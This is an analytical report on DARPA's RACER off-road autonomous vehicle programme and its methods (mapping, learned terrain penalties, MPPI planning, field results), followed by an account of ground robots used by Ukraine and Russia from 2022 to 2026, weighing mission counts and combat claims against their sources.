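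Earlier autonomous military vehicles drove slowly off road. DARPA's *Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency* (2020), a call for research proposals, put their average speed in complex terrain at no more than 2.5 m/s, or 5.6 mph. Their software still judged the ground mainly by its shape. Civilian self-driving cars offered limited help because they had orderly roads, detailed maps and millions of hours of driving data. Off-road vehicles encounter soft soil, plants that bend and hundreds of kinds of obstacles.

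### What the vehicles had to do

RACER teams received the boundaries of the course, some waypoints and an end point, but no corridor of passable ground like the one in Stanley's route file. They could use satellite positioning when it was available, but only to within about ten metres. They could also use a coarse 1:50,000 map, but not maps from their own earlier runs. This was far too little information to steer by.

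According to AFCEA's *DARPA Envisions Commercial Uses for Autonomous Off-Road Vehicles*, the speed goal came from the M1 Abrams tank, which programme manager Stuart Young estimated to average about 28 km/h (17 mph) across country. DARPA initially wanted vehicles to average 18 km/h in the first phase, with a person stepping in no more than once every 2 km, and 29 km/h in the second, with no more than one intervention every 10 km.

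To meet the second goal, a vehicle must go about five times as far between interventions as the Army's vehicles did in 2002 and 2003. But at 29 km/h it would cover the required 10 km in 21 minutes, about as long as those slower vehicles went without help. A soldier overseeing five RACER vehicles that only just met the goal would have to help one of them about every four minutes.

### Two vehicles and eight experiments

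DARPA gave every team the same wheeled vehicle, so that differences in the results would come from the software. It was a modified Polaris buggy, 11 feet long and weighing 2 tons, with several lidars, paired cameras, infrared cameras, radar and motion sensors. Army Technology reported that it produced 4 terabytes of sensor data an hour. Carnegie Mellon University, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and the University of Washington wrote software for it in the first phase. The teams that continued into the second phase were JPL and the University of Washington, which worked with Overland AI.

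The second phase also added a 12-ton tracked vehicle, 20 feet long. It used the Textron M5 chassis, which the Army had already tried in its Robotic Combat Vehicle experiments. The vehicle steers by driving its two tracks at different speeds, so software that had learned how the buggy turns could not transfer to it unchanged.

The table lists what DARPA and JPL published about the field experiments. A dash means that their announcements give no figure.

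| Experiment | Date | Site | Distance | Speed | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March–April 2022 | Fort Irwin, California | Over 40 runs of about 2 miles | Just under 20 mph reached | – |
| 2 | September 2022 | Camp Roberts, California | – | – | – |
| 3 | March 2023 | Fort Irwin | 246 miles in over 55 runs | About 25 mph reached, 10 mph average | – |
| 4 | Late 2023 | Army training areas, Texas | Over 150 miles in over 30 runs | Up to 30 mph | – |
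| 5 | 2024 | Fort Cavazos, Texas | "Record" | "Record" | – |
| 6 and 7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 8 | Late 2025 | Fort Irwin | – | – | – |

DARPA's *RACER's Off-Road Autonomous Vehicles Teams Expand to a Second Course Location* (2022) gives the figures for the first experiment. In that experiment, the teams struggled most to recognise and avoid obstacles at higher speeds. At Camp Roberts, they also faced steep hills and slippery ground.

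RACER's third experiment covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 mph (16 km/h), according to DARPA's *RACER's off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023). That is well above the 5.6 mph of earlier systems but slightly below the first-phase goal, though the vehicles may have met the goal while moving if the hours include stops. Stanley averaged 19.1 mph, but mostly on dirt roads.

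Young said that the teams had reduced their interaction with the vehicles, but DARPA did not say how often people had stepped in. Nobody outside the programme can therefore tell whether the vehicles did much better or much worse than the goal, which allowed about 200 interventions over 246 miles. The buggies had nobody aboard, but a safety operator followed each run in another vehicle, as DARPA's staff had done in the Urban Challenge.

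The Texas experiment is the best published evidence that the software could cope with unfamiliar ground. According to DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024), neither team had driven there, seen sensor data from the area, or practiced before the official runs. The buggies crossed creeks and overgrown ditches, and did equally well at night. The teams could improve their software during the experiment, so the earlier runs served as some practice for the later ones.

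The tracked vehicle also drove more than 30 miles in Texas, but it was only following set routes to test its controls and collect data, so those miles are not evidence that it could find its own way. JPL (2024) claimed that the fifth experiment set new project records for speed and distance, but gave no figures for either.

### Position without satellites

A vehicle can measure its own movement by comparing one lidar scan with the next. If every tree ahead is half a metre nearer in the second scan, the vehicle has probably moved half a metre forward. *AlphaTruck* (Rana, Thorpe and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-fifth-scale truck that works this way, built by the University of Texas and the Army Research Laboratory. Its software combines the scans with accelerometer and gyroscope readings to estimate the truck's position and orientation about 200 times a second. It does not use wheel rotation,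 which Stanley relied on when it lost its satellite signal, because wheels slip too much at speed on loose ground.

Small errors add up with this method. If the estimate drifts by half a percent of the distance travelled, then after 10 km the vehicle is 50 metres from where its software places it. This hardly affects how well it avoids trees, because its sensors measure where they are relative to the vehicle. The error matters if the vehicle has to reach a bridge or report an enemy position to artillery. AlphaTruck corrects its drift by matching its scans to an earlier map, if there is one, and otherwise by satellite. The same group has worked on matching what the truck sees to aerial photographs, which would require recent pictures but no signal.

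Other fast off-road tests still depend on satellites. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size Polaris had only one sensor, a combined satellite and motion unit accurate to 3.6 cm, and its software was given the terrain and obstacles in advance. The test concerned control at the vehicle's limits, so it provides little evidence about whether a vehicle can find its way over unsurveyed ground.

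### An overhead map with the gaps filled in

Once the software knows how the vehicle has moved, it can combine many scans into one map. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Carnegie Mellon and Field AI, a company that came out of DARPA-funded research at JPL. The map covers a square 100 metres across, centred on the vehicle and divided into cells 40 cm wide and 10 cm high. For each lidar point, the software finds the matching spot in the camera image and attaches a description of its appearance from a large pre-trained image network. Tall grass and a rock, which Stanley's software confused, therefore get different descriptions even if they have the same shape.

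The software also removes cells that turn out to be empty. It counts a miss each time a later laser beam passes through a cell that once seemed solid, and deletes the cell when misses exceed three quarters of its readings. A cell with one hit would disappear after four misses. This should help with drifting dust, which had delayed Boss.

Much of the map stays empty because bushes and slopes hide what is behind them. Triest and colleagues trained a network on recorded drives to fill in the gaps. If a vehicle passes a thicket and then sees a gully behind it, the recording contains both the incomplete map from before and the fuller map from afterwards. The network can learn to predict the fuller map from the incomplete one without anyone labelling the data.

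On recorded drives at the main test site, this training cut the average gap between the planned paths and a human driver's by 21 percent. At a second site, the improvement was 9 percent. The system had trained only on the first site, so the smaller figure may be the better guide to new places, although both figures come from the same study.

DARPA considers RACER's way of predicting terrain the program's most significant accomplishment. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares it to driving over a hill on a country road, where a driver doesn't brake at the crest because roads rarely end there. Off road, a driver has less reason to be confident, because there may well be a ditch on the far side of a rise.

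### Learning which ground is passable

Even with a complete map, a vehicle still needs a way to choose which ground to drive on. Young told AFCEA that RACER would never have as much data as the self-driving car industry, so its teams used methods in which robots partly train themselves, along with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's preferences from their actions.

TravSUITE learns its terrain penalties from routes people drove, much as Crusher's software did. It plans the path with the lowest total penalty to a point that a driver reached, then compares that path with the driver's. If its path went through a bush that the driver went around, it raises the penalty for terrain that only its path crossed and lowers it for terrain that only the driver crossed. Triest and colleagues trained it on about four hours of driving recorded in all four seasons.

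What the software learns depends on who is driving. NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022) reports that Carnegie Mellon's RACER team worked with an off-road racing team. A racing driver will show the software that a vehicle can cross ground an ordinary driver would avoid, but not how to stay out of sight.

A vehicle can also learn which ground is passable from where it has already driven. In *Self-Supervised Traversability Learning with Online Prototype Adaptation for Off-Road Autonomous Driving* (2025), Bu, Sun and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology labelled the ground their vehicle had driven over as passable and the clear obstacles in its lidar data as impassable, then trained a network to tell the two apart by appearance. The vehicle kept updating its examples of passable ground as it drove, much as Stanley's camera software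 had learned the colour of the road. The system ran ten times a second and supplied the map for a 5.5 km autonomous drive.

These methods give each patch of ground one penalty, but the danger often depends on speed. A car may crawl through a ditch or jump it, yet get stuck at a speed in between. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation*, a study that DARPA partly funded, therefore made the penalty *T* a function of speed *v*:

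*T* = *A* exp(−(*v* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²).

Here *A* is the worst penalty, *μ* is the speed at which it occurs and *σ* sets how quickly the penalty falls at speeds above or below *μ*. For a ditch with *A* = 1, *μ* = 3 m/s and *σ* = 1 m/s, the penalty is 1 at 3 m/s, 0.14 at 1 m/s and 0.01 at 6 m/s. To find *A*, *μ* and *σ* for real ground, the team drove over the same place at several speeds and scored each run, with rollover risk making up 80 percent of the score and time and energy the rest. They then trained a network to predict the three values from the shape of the ground.

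In simulation, the method cut detours by an average of 75 percent compared with the same planner using penalties that ignored speed, but it cut time by only 4 to 6 percent. In tests with a one-fifth-scale car, the method took the car straight across a snow-filled ditch in 2.0 seconds, while the ordinary planner took 5.0 seconds to go around. At another ditch, the times were 13.5 and 15.4 seconds. A small car can survive landings that might break a 12-ton vehicle, and the study did not test anything of that size.

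### Allowing for doubt

A learned penalty may be wrong, especially for something absent from the software's training data. TravSUITE therefore predicts a range of possible penalties for each cell and the probability of each penalty. For example, one patch might have a certain penalty of 3 points, while another has an 80 percent chance of a 1-point penalty and a 20 percent chance of an 11-point penalty. Both average 3, so a planner that uses averages would treat them alike.

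A cautious planner can instead average only the worst outcomes, a measure called conditional value at risk. For the worst 20 percent, the average is still 3 for the first patch but 11 for the second, so the planner avoids the second. TravSUITE becomes more cautious when the vehicle is moving fast and less cautious when it has almost stopped. A vehicle that was always very cautious might never push through tall grass.

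### Choosing among hundreds of paths

Stanley's planner had considered only sideways shifts, but many newer off-road systems use model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which can consider almost any combination of steering and speed. The software starts from its last plan and makes hundreds of random variations. It simulates where each would take the vehicle and adds up the penalties along the way, together with a penalty for ending far from the goal. It then combines the variations, giving cheaper ones more weight:

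*wᵢ* = exp(−*Sᵢ*/*λ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(−*Sⱼ*/*λ*).

Here *wᵢ* is the weight of path *i*, *Sᵢ* is its total cost, and the sum runs over all the paths. The constant *λ* controls how much extra weight the lowest-cost paths get. Suppose a tree stands ahead, the software has tried three paths, and *λ* is 2.

| Path | First steering command | Cost | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear of the tree | 10° left | 10 | 0.73 |
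| Close to the tree | 4° left | 12 | 0.27 |
| Into the tree | Straight on | 100 | 0.00 |

The new command is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 4, or about 8.4 degrees left. If *λ* were 0.5, the first path would have 98 percent of the weight and the command would be almost 10 degrees. The vehicle carries out only the first instant of the plan, then repeats the calculation with new sensor data.

Averaging can produce a path that hits an obstacle. If one good path passes 10 degrees to the left of a tree and an equally good one passes 10 degrees to the right, their average goes straight into the trunk. The software can guard against this by checking the combined path before using it.

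AlphaTruck simulates 600 variations 50 times a second, each covering two seconds in 100 steps. That is 3 million steps a second on a computer small enough for a truck weighing 11 to 13 kg. At its top speed of about 10 m/s, the truck travels 20 metres in the two seconds it plans ahead. Under the braking assumptions used earlier for Stanley, it would need about 16 metres to stop. Rana and colleagues found that above about 10 m/s the sensor data smears and the truck cannot sense far enough ahead to react, so faster planning alone would not let it go much faster.

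### TravSUITE in the snow

Triest and colleagues tested four versions of their software on a full-size all-terrain vehicle, on a snowy course of about 1.4 km. A safety operator stepped in if the vehicle was about to hit something or had stopped making progress. Their count of interventions includes those due to collisions.

| Version | Interventions | Due to collisions | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
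| Learned penalties, gaps not filled in | 4 | 1 | 4.33 m/s |
| Gaps filled in, hand-designed penalties | 1 | 1 | 5.23 m/s |
| Gaps filled in, learned penalties | 2 | 2 | 4.79 m/s |
| Gaps filled in, learned penalties, allowance for doubt | 1 | 0 | 4.49 m/s |

Without the filled-in map, the vehicle headed for a waypoint through vegetation it could not see properly and got stuck. In another case, the vehicle met a group of traffic cones, which had not appeared in the training data. The version that used only learned penalties planned a path through the cones, while the version that also accounted for uncertainty went around them.

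The paper's summary claims 80 percent fewer navigation errors and 5 percent higher speed. From the first version to the last, interventions fell from four to one, or 75 percent, and speed rose by 3.7 percent. Adding collisions to interventions would give a fall from five to one, or 80 percent, but would count collisions twice. The hand-designed version also needed only one intervention and was 16 percent faster than the last version, so the main evidence for learned penalties is the avoided collision.

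One intervention in 1.4 km is also too little data to estimate the rate reliably. If interventions happen at random, the 90 percent confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 300 metres to one every 27 km. That range includes both of RACER's goals and performance much worse than either.

The study, which used Field AI's money and staff, tested methods of the kind Young described but did not measure RACER's own software. Neither did the work on AlphaTruck and the Chinese vehicle. These results show that the methods can work on real vehicles, but not how well the RACER vehicles performed.

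### The trials with soldiers

In October 2025 the Army's 36th Engineer Brigade used RACER's tracked vehicle in a mine-clearing demonstration at Fort Hood, Texas. The soldiers paired it with an M58 line charge, which uses a rocket to pull a string of explosives across a minefield and blast a path. A crew normally has to drive to the edge of the minefield, often under fire, so an uncrewed vehicle could save lives even if a person still fired the charge. DARPA did not report who fired it or how far the vehicle drove by itself.

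In November the reconnaissance squadron of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment used the buggies in a mock battle at Fort Irwin, where it played the enemy force. The buggies carried surveillance equipment on long scouting missions, and Young said they could replace scouts who would otherwise go 12 or 15 km into enemy territory. A sergeant who used the system said it was working very well. The battle was a harder test than a DARPA course because the other side had its own plans. DARPA published no distances, interventions or losses.

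American troops assessed Overland AI's ULTRA vehicle for delivering supplies during an exercise in the country of Georgia in July 2025, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. Army Tests Innovative Autonomous Tactical Vehicle Prototype* (2025).

DARPA said in January 2026 that the promise of the Grand Challenge "is being fulfilled 20 years later". The agency claimed that RACER's software could drive any vehicle with suitable sensors over difficult ground, without GPS or a mapped route, and at speeds useful to the armed forces. Young added that retraining for a new environment now took a day instead of weeks.

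The published distances and speeds support part of this, showing that the buggies covered hundreds of miles of rough country, some of it new to their software. The figures are DARPA's own, but they are specific enough to check against later tests. The claims about driving without human help, working on any vehicle and retraining in a day rest only on DARPA's word. In the same announcement, DARPA invited private equity firms to invest in the technology, so the announcement was partly promotional.

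DARPA's *Pushing the edge of what's possible for off-road autonomy* (2025) describes RACER's aim as travel without roads, signs, maps or GPS, and the program made real progress towards that. The Army had also wanted combat vehicles, but RACER supplied only the driving for those. Young told AFCEA that detecting and avoiding enemy forces was a "next-level skill" that would typically "require different sensing and different algorithms". Even wire fences were still a problem when he spoke, because the software had no category for barbed wire.

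## Ground robots in the war in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Most of the ground robots that Ukraine and Russia have sent to the front since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 are small electric carriers with a camera and a data link, and a soldier steers them from a screen. They are much simpler than DARPA's off-road vehicles, which carried several lidars and drove themselves across training areas. No army had used ground robots on this scale in a war before. Ukraine logged over 31,000 missions in October 2026, about as many as the Pentagon had counted in total for its ground robots by 2008.

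### What the mission counts include

Ukraine's Defence Ministry counted 25,143 ground robot missions in August 2026, more than three times the January figure, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. The ministry later revised its figures slightly. The table shows the revised figures, from Slovo i Dilo's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026), alongside the ministry's count of Russian ground robots that Ukrainian drones destroyed or disabled, from Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026).

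| Month of 2026 | Ukrainian robot missions | Russian robots hit |
|---|---|---|
| January | 7,511 | 460 |
| February | 7,960 | 293 |
| March | 9,072 | 215 |
| April | 11,028 | 223 |
| May | 14,059 | 323 |
| June | 16,663 | 370 |
| July | 19,935 | 456 |
| August | 25,136 | 511 |
| September | 28,491 | 498 |
| October | 31,398 | 466 |
| 1–23 November | – | 258 |

Both columns are claims by one side in the war. The missions are supply and evacuation runs that units recorded in DELTA, the Ukrainian forces' digital battlefield system. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) explains that a unit earns points for each successful run and can spend them on equipment. This gives units a reason to log every trip, so some of the growth may come from better record-keeping. Purchases rose too, which suggests that much of the growth is real. By mid-year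 the ministry had contracted more than 22,000 robots, nearly twice as many as in all of 2025, according to *UGVs have completed more than 66,300 missions since beginning of year* (2026).

The tonnage is less certain. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said that ground robots delivered almost 300 tonnes to his troops in October 2025, according to UNN's *In October, our aerial unmanned systems hit 77,000 enemy targets* (2025). But a month later an officer of the 3rd Assault Brigade told Kyiv Post that his robots alone moved up to 370 tonnes a month. Both figures can be right only if the two men were counting different things.

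Ground robots in Ukraine mostly carry supplies. *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a BBC report that robots carried up to 90 percent of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk in November 2025. In one unit, a Termit robot made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours per trip, according to the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive*.

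Estimates of the share of wounded evacuated by robot differ widely. A medical commander in the 3rd Assault Brigade told Kyiv Post that robots evacuated about 80 percent of the brigade's wounded. UA.News' *Відео* (2026) puts the share for all medical evacuations at no more than 0.3 percent. These figures would be hard to reconcile even if no other brigade used robots for evacuation. Ukraine has about 150 combat brigades, so if the 3rd Assault Brigade had an average number of wounded, its robot evacuations alone would make up about 0.5 percent of the total (0.8 / 150). The total used for the lower figure may include transfers between hospitals, which don't require robots.

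Combat missions are a tiny fraction of ground robot missions. In September 2026, Ukraine's state-run UNITED24 Media wrote of "dozens" of assaults. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) reports that NC13, a strike unit in the 3rd Assault Brigade, claimed more than 60 assaults and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months. Together these missions come to about one for every 850 supply and evacuation runs in the ministry's count for January to September.

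### Why both armies needed them

By late 2023 aerial drones had made it extremely dangerous to drive anything near the front. The main threat was the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft packed with explosive that a pilot flies into its target by video. Jamming can break the radio link to such a drone, so Russia increasingly used drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. These drones extended the danger further behind Ukrainian lines. In October 2025 Syrskyi said this "kill zone" was 20 km deep. Soldiers told Kyiv Post that any supply truck in the open would be seen from the air and hit by artillery, mortars or an FPV drone.

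A small electric robot is also at risk in this zone, but it raises less dust than a truck, makes less noise and is easier to hide under branches. It can drive up to a dugout, whereas a pickup may have to stop dozens of metres short, leaving soldiers to carry a casualty to it across open ground. If a drone destroys the robot on its way forward, nobody dies. The 3rd Assault Brigade paid about $22,000 for a basic model.

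Using robots still takes many people. In the brigade's evacuations, an aerial drone first checks the route, then FPV drones may fly cover, and sometimes a second ground robot carrying jammers drives alongside. Moving one wounded soldier takes about three hours and involves at least half a dozen parts of the brigade. Adevărul's *Ucraina a lansat primul atac mecanizat cu roboți din istorie* describes a more extreme case from November 2025, in which a robot covered 64 km in just under six hours to bring out a soldier who had been trapped in an occupied settlement for more than a month. A Russian drone dropped a munition on the robot on the way back, but its armoured capsule protected him.

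Ukraine also lacked enough infantry to hold a front more than 1,000 km long. Andriy Biletsky, who commands the Third Army Corps, argued that units using robots could need up to 30 percent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 percent fewer. He is not a neutral forecaster, since his corps is the one best known for using such robots. Valerii Zaluzhnyi, a former commander-in-chief, agreed that robots were reducing casualties but said that they could not yet replace people at scale. According to Kirichenko, when small groups of Russians slip into a town, soldiers still have to clear the buildings and stay there because robots cannot.

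Official claims about lives saved need careful reading. NC13 advertises 6,000 lives saved, but its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Tucha that this is the number of people robots replaced on strike missions. The unit sent two explosive robots to destroy a dugout, for example, where it might otherwise have sent eight soldiers, most of whom would probably have survived.

### The robot that held a crossroads

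The best-known combat case involves the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, made by the Ukrainian company DevDroid. NC13 says one of these robots held a contested crossroads for 45 days in 2025 in place of an infantry team, with no Ukrainian losses. *Our terminator* (2025), published by the Ukrainian military's news agency, ArmyInform, claims that the robot's fire stopped every Russian attempt to break through.

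The robot drove to the forward position each day and withdrew to cover each evening, according to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*. UNIAN's *Роботи не кровоточать*, citing Zinkevych's interview with Business Insider, reports that a crew about 4 km behind the line serviced it every two days. Servicing took four hours at first and two after the unit bought spare batteries. The gun carried 300 rounds, enough for well under a minute of continuous fire, so the operator must have fired in short bursts.

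Aerial drones watched the area throughout and passed the positions of Russian soldiers to the robot's operator, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026). Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) puts the operator about 10 km away. Zinkevych told the Telegraph that the Russians never hit the gun or realized it was a robot, according to LBC's *Ukraine deploys robotic machine gunner that held back Russian troops for weeks*. The Russians were attacking in poor weather, when ordinary drones could not see them well. The weather would help explain why the gun was useful and why Russian drones did not find it.

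Nearly everything in this account comes from the unit, its parent corps or the manufacturer. Zinkevych gave the first detailed version in an interview with DevDroid, which sells the robot for $26,000 to $29,000, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*. The corps released aerial footage of the robot firing in a field and a short clip of it shooting at an unknown target. Business Insider, whose article newscontroller (2025) reposted, could not verify where or when the corps had filmed the robot.

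The date of the mission is also uncertain. Kyiv Post puts it in late October and early November 2025, but also says the story was already public on 15 November, so a 45-day mission must have begun by 1 October. A corps spokesperson later said it took place in the summer. That fits Zinkevych's statement that the mission's success led the brigade to expand his platoon into a separate unit, since UNIAN dates the expansion to September.

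The claim is plausible if it means only that a robot the Russians had not spotted fired a machine gun from one position on most days for six weeks, with drones finding its targets. The evidence does not show how many attacks the robot faced or whether it stopped them by itself.

### The attack near Dobropillya

In the summer of 2026, Ukrainian operators used robots to attack a five-man Russian squad that had slipped behind Ukrainian lines and occupied some small buildings north of Dobropillya, in the Donetsk region. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine’s front line*, writes that the operators killed all five with three aerial drones and two ground robots that each carried a heavy machine gun. The squad had expected to hear rifle fire from nearby troops before any counterattack, but the Ukrainians attacked without sending troops.

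This is probably the attack that Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment publicised on 17 July. RBC-Ukraine's *Українські бійці провели штурм дронами та наземним роботом* (2026) identifies the ground robot as a Droid TW 12.7. The regiment's drone commander, "Artem", described the attack in Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră*. The machine guns fired on the position while aerial drones scouted and corrected the aim. One soldier ran to a nearby building for shelter, and an FPV drone hit him. In intercepted radio messages, the Russians reported machine-gun fire without realising that robots were behind it. Artem said all the ground robots returned to base.

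The combination made sense because each kind of robot made up for a weakness of the other. Machine guns can keep people pinned down for minutes, which a drone that explodes on impact cannot do, while a drone can fly round a wall that stops bullets. But the regiment supplied both the video and the story, and the location is somewhat unclear. According to Antena 3, the Russian Defence Ministry said that two machine-gun robots had fought near Orikhiv, which is in another region. The target was also easy by the standards of this war, because the five men were cut off from their own side and did not know that anyone had found them.

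In December 2024, according to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukrainian ground robots armed with machine guns attacked without infantry near Lyptsi, in the Kharkiv region. The Wall Street Journal viewed Ukrainian footage of what was probably the same operation, in which the Khartiia brigade used about 50 aerial drones and an unspecified number of ground robots. 404 Media's *Ukraine says Russians are surrendering to robots* reports that soldiers then walked in to secure the position. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that robots and drones had captured a position and taken prisoners by themselves for the first time in the war.

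### Twenty-eight robots and no infantry

The largest reported robot attack failed. In late October 2026 the Third Army Corps apparently sent 28 ground robots against Russian positions in the Lyman sector. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026) traces the story to Russian sources. A pro-Russian blogger circulated footage on 1 November, and a Russian military channel described the robots' weapons four days later:

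| Robots | Weapon |
|---|---|
| 18 | Two AT4 anti-tank launchers each |
| 2 | One Mk 19 automatic grenade launcher each |
| 8 | Explosives, to detonate with the vehicle |

The weapons help explain why the attack was difficult. An AT4 fires once and is accurate only to a few hundred metres, so 18 of the robots had two shots each and had to drive close to the enemy to use them. The eight explosive robots had to reach the trench itself. Only the two Mk 19s could fire from a distance, up to 2,200 metres according to 24tv.ua's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*. The other 26 robots had to cross open ground with many Russian drones overhead.

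Russian scouts spotted the column of 28 armed Ukrainian robots early. FPV drones and drones dropping munitions then attacked it, and Russian commentators said that it had no air cover. According to *Ukraine tung 28 robot lao vào phòng tuyến Nga* (2026), the footage shows drones hitting the approaching robots, with no clear sign that any reached the Russian line. In *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, Axe (2026) concluded that the Russian drones had won this time but expected Ukraine's growing production to make later attempts possible.

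By 6 November the Ukrainian command had not publicly confirmed the attack. The number of robots and the loss of all 28 are Russian claims, and reports disagree about the date and the village, but the video makes it likely that drones destroyed many robots. 24tv.ua presented the attack as a technological breakthrough in which Ukraine lost nobody. Its point about casualties is fair. At the price the 3rd Assault Brigade paid for a basic model, 28 robots would cost about $616,000 without weapons, roughly a fifth of the price of one American Robotic Combat Vehicle. But Ukraine gained no ground, and without infantry, nobody could have occupied the trench even if the attack had succeeded.

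### Russian robots and the loss rate

Russia also uses ground robots mainly for supply. Lenta.ru's *Наземные роботы ВС России доставили свыше 25 тысяч тонн грузов* (2026) reports a claim by Vladimir Konovalov, chief of staff of Russia's military logistics service, that they had delivered more than 25,000 tonnes of cargo in 2026. TechRadar's *Not 300 but almost* (2026) cites reports that Russia has 32 types of ground robot and has used at least 20 of them in combat. In November 2025, Kyiv Post described Russian use as only experimental, but that description was out of date by the end of January if Ukraine hit 460 Russian robots that month.

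Ukraine claims that its drones hit Russian ground robots 4,073 times between January and 23 November. Officials checked a video of each hit, which makes the count more reliable than most wartime claims, although a robot could be counted twice if the Russians repaired it. Konovalov's figure of 25,000 tonnes allows a very rough estimate of the loss rate. If Russian robots carry 200 to 300 kg per trip, as Ukraine's ministry says its own do, that tonnage would take 83,000 to 125,000 trips, and 4,073 hits would mean that drones stopped 3 to 5 percent of them. At 4 percent, a robot would last 25 trips on average. The true rate is higher if Konovalov inflated the tonnage, and mines, artillery and breakdowns would raise it further.

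Even this estimate cannot be made for Ukraine's own robots, because the ministry counts successful missions but not attempts. The medical commander told Kyiv Post that the brigade sometimes loses robots because they get hit, get stuck or break down. Noone put Ukraine's fleet at several thousand in September 2026, far below the 22,000 on contract by midsummer. The gap must include both undelivered robots and losses, but nobody has published the proportions.

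### Who drives and who fires

In a control room that Kyiv Post visited, two operators steered a robot by video along a muddy path beside a wood. The robot caught on something they could not make out on the screen, and they spun its tracks until it came free. A 21-year-old staff officer nearby followed more than 25 video feeds from ground and air to help her commander decide where to send each robot. The army escorted the reporter and checked the article for security, but a scene of operators struggling to free a robot is not obvious propaganda.

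According to the Ukrainian units, people also decide when to shoot, an arrangement usually called having a human in the loop. ArmyInform says that operators controlled the Droid from a shelter, and TechRadar reports that Ukrainian forces are unwilling to automate target selection because a malfunction could kill civilians or their own soldiers. The operator at the crossroads could check the view from the robot's camera against reports from the drones above. A person watching the screen can also notice a surrender, which Arkin's software needed another program to recognise.

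Manufacturers and headlines suggest more autonomy than this. DevDroid advertises AI that helps the Droid drive itself, and readers can easily assume the AI also controls the gun. OECD's *Ukrainian AI Robot Gunner Repels Russian Forces on Eastern Front* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an "AI system" directly engaging Russian troops but also lists remote piloting among the robot's features. 24tv.ua writes that robots dropped behind Russian lines by large drones move to their targets autonomously, but does not explain whether an operator is still steering.

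The link between operator and robot has improved since Russia's Uran-9 lost contact a few hundred metres from its operators in Syria. Many Ukrainian robots carry a terminal for Starlink, the satellite internet service, so hills and buildings block the signal less. Robert Tollast, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that Starlink resists jamming by switching rapidly between frequencies, though it is "not impervious". In February 2026 Starlink blocked Russian forces from using its terminals, which gave Ukraine an advantage but also showed how much an army that steers its robots through Starlink depends on one company.

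### Why people still do the driving

Autonomous driving is difficult in Ukraine partly because of the terrain. Tracks and shellfire have churned up the land between the armies, and Noone reports that even robots with the latest machine vision have difficulty crossing it. Off-road software such as RACER's might do better, but the RACER vehicles carried far more sensors than a $22,000 carrier. *Tele-Traversability* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of remote driving that does not deal with Ukraine, describes another difficulty, which arises when a person and software share the driving. The operator judges the ground from delayed, incomplete video and the robot judges it from its own sensors, so they can disagree about whether a puddle is passable. If the software then stops the robot in the open, the operator may lose it to a drone.

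Expensive sensors are also harder to justify because the robots don't last long. If a $22,000 carrier lasts 25 trips, each trip costs $880. Adding $11,000 of sensors and computers would raise the price to $33,000, and the robot would have to last 37 or 38 trips to keep the same cost per trip. Better driving might achieve that where most robots are lost to mud, but it would help little where most are lost to FPV drones.

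Designs also change quickly. The 3rd Assault Brigade began with a few robots in 2023, and manufacturers altered the machines based on its feedback. A soldier can learn how a new robot handles in a few trips, but driving software tuned to one chassis may not suit the next, as happened in the RACER program when it moved from a wheeled buggy to a tracked vehicle.

### What happens when the link fails

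An enemy can jam the radio and satellite signals that control ground robots, and a fibre-optic cable can catch on trees and snap. Kirichenko writes that ground robots are harder to jam than aerial drones, while 24tv.ua stresses that hills and vegetation already weaken a signal at ground level. Both can be right, since a satellite link avoids many of the obstacles that block a radio on the ground. Tollast says that Russia is working with China on cheaper ways to block Starlink, because Ukrainian drones keep destroying Russia's truck-sized jammers.

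Ukraine's first response is to fit a robot with several communication links. If each of two links failed on one trip in ten, and the failures were unrelated, both would fail on one trip in a hundred. But a jammer that covers both frequencies, or a blast that breaks both antennas, can disable both links at once.

The other response is to let the robot drive itself. In November 2026, soldiers of the Lava drone regiment, part of the National Guard's Khartiia corps, said a robot with AI had driven nearly 20 km along a set route without an operator. UA.News reports that they had first scanned the route with a laser to build a three-dimensional model, and that cameras and other sensors helped the robot navigate and detect obstacles. The soldiers said autonomous driving would keep the robot moving if Starlink failed and free operators to watch for mines and FPV ambushes.

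They called the mission a world first, which it may be for combat. The driving was closer to the Urban Challenge than to RACER, because the robot had a model of the ground in advance. Such a model suits a supply route that robots use every day, until shells change the road, but it doesn't help on ground that nobody has been able to scan.

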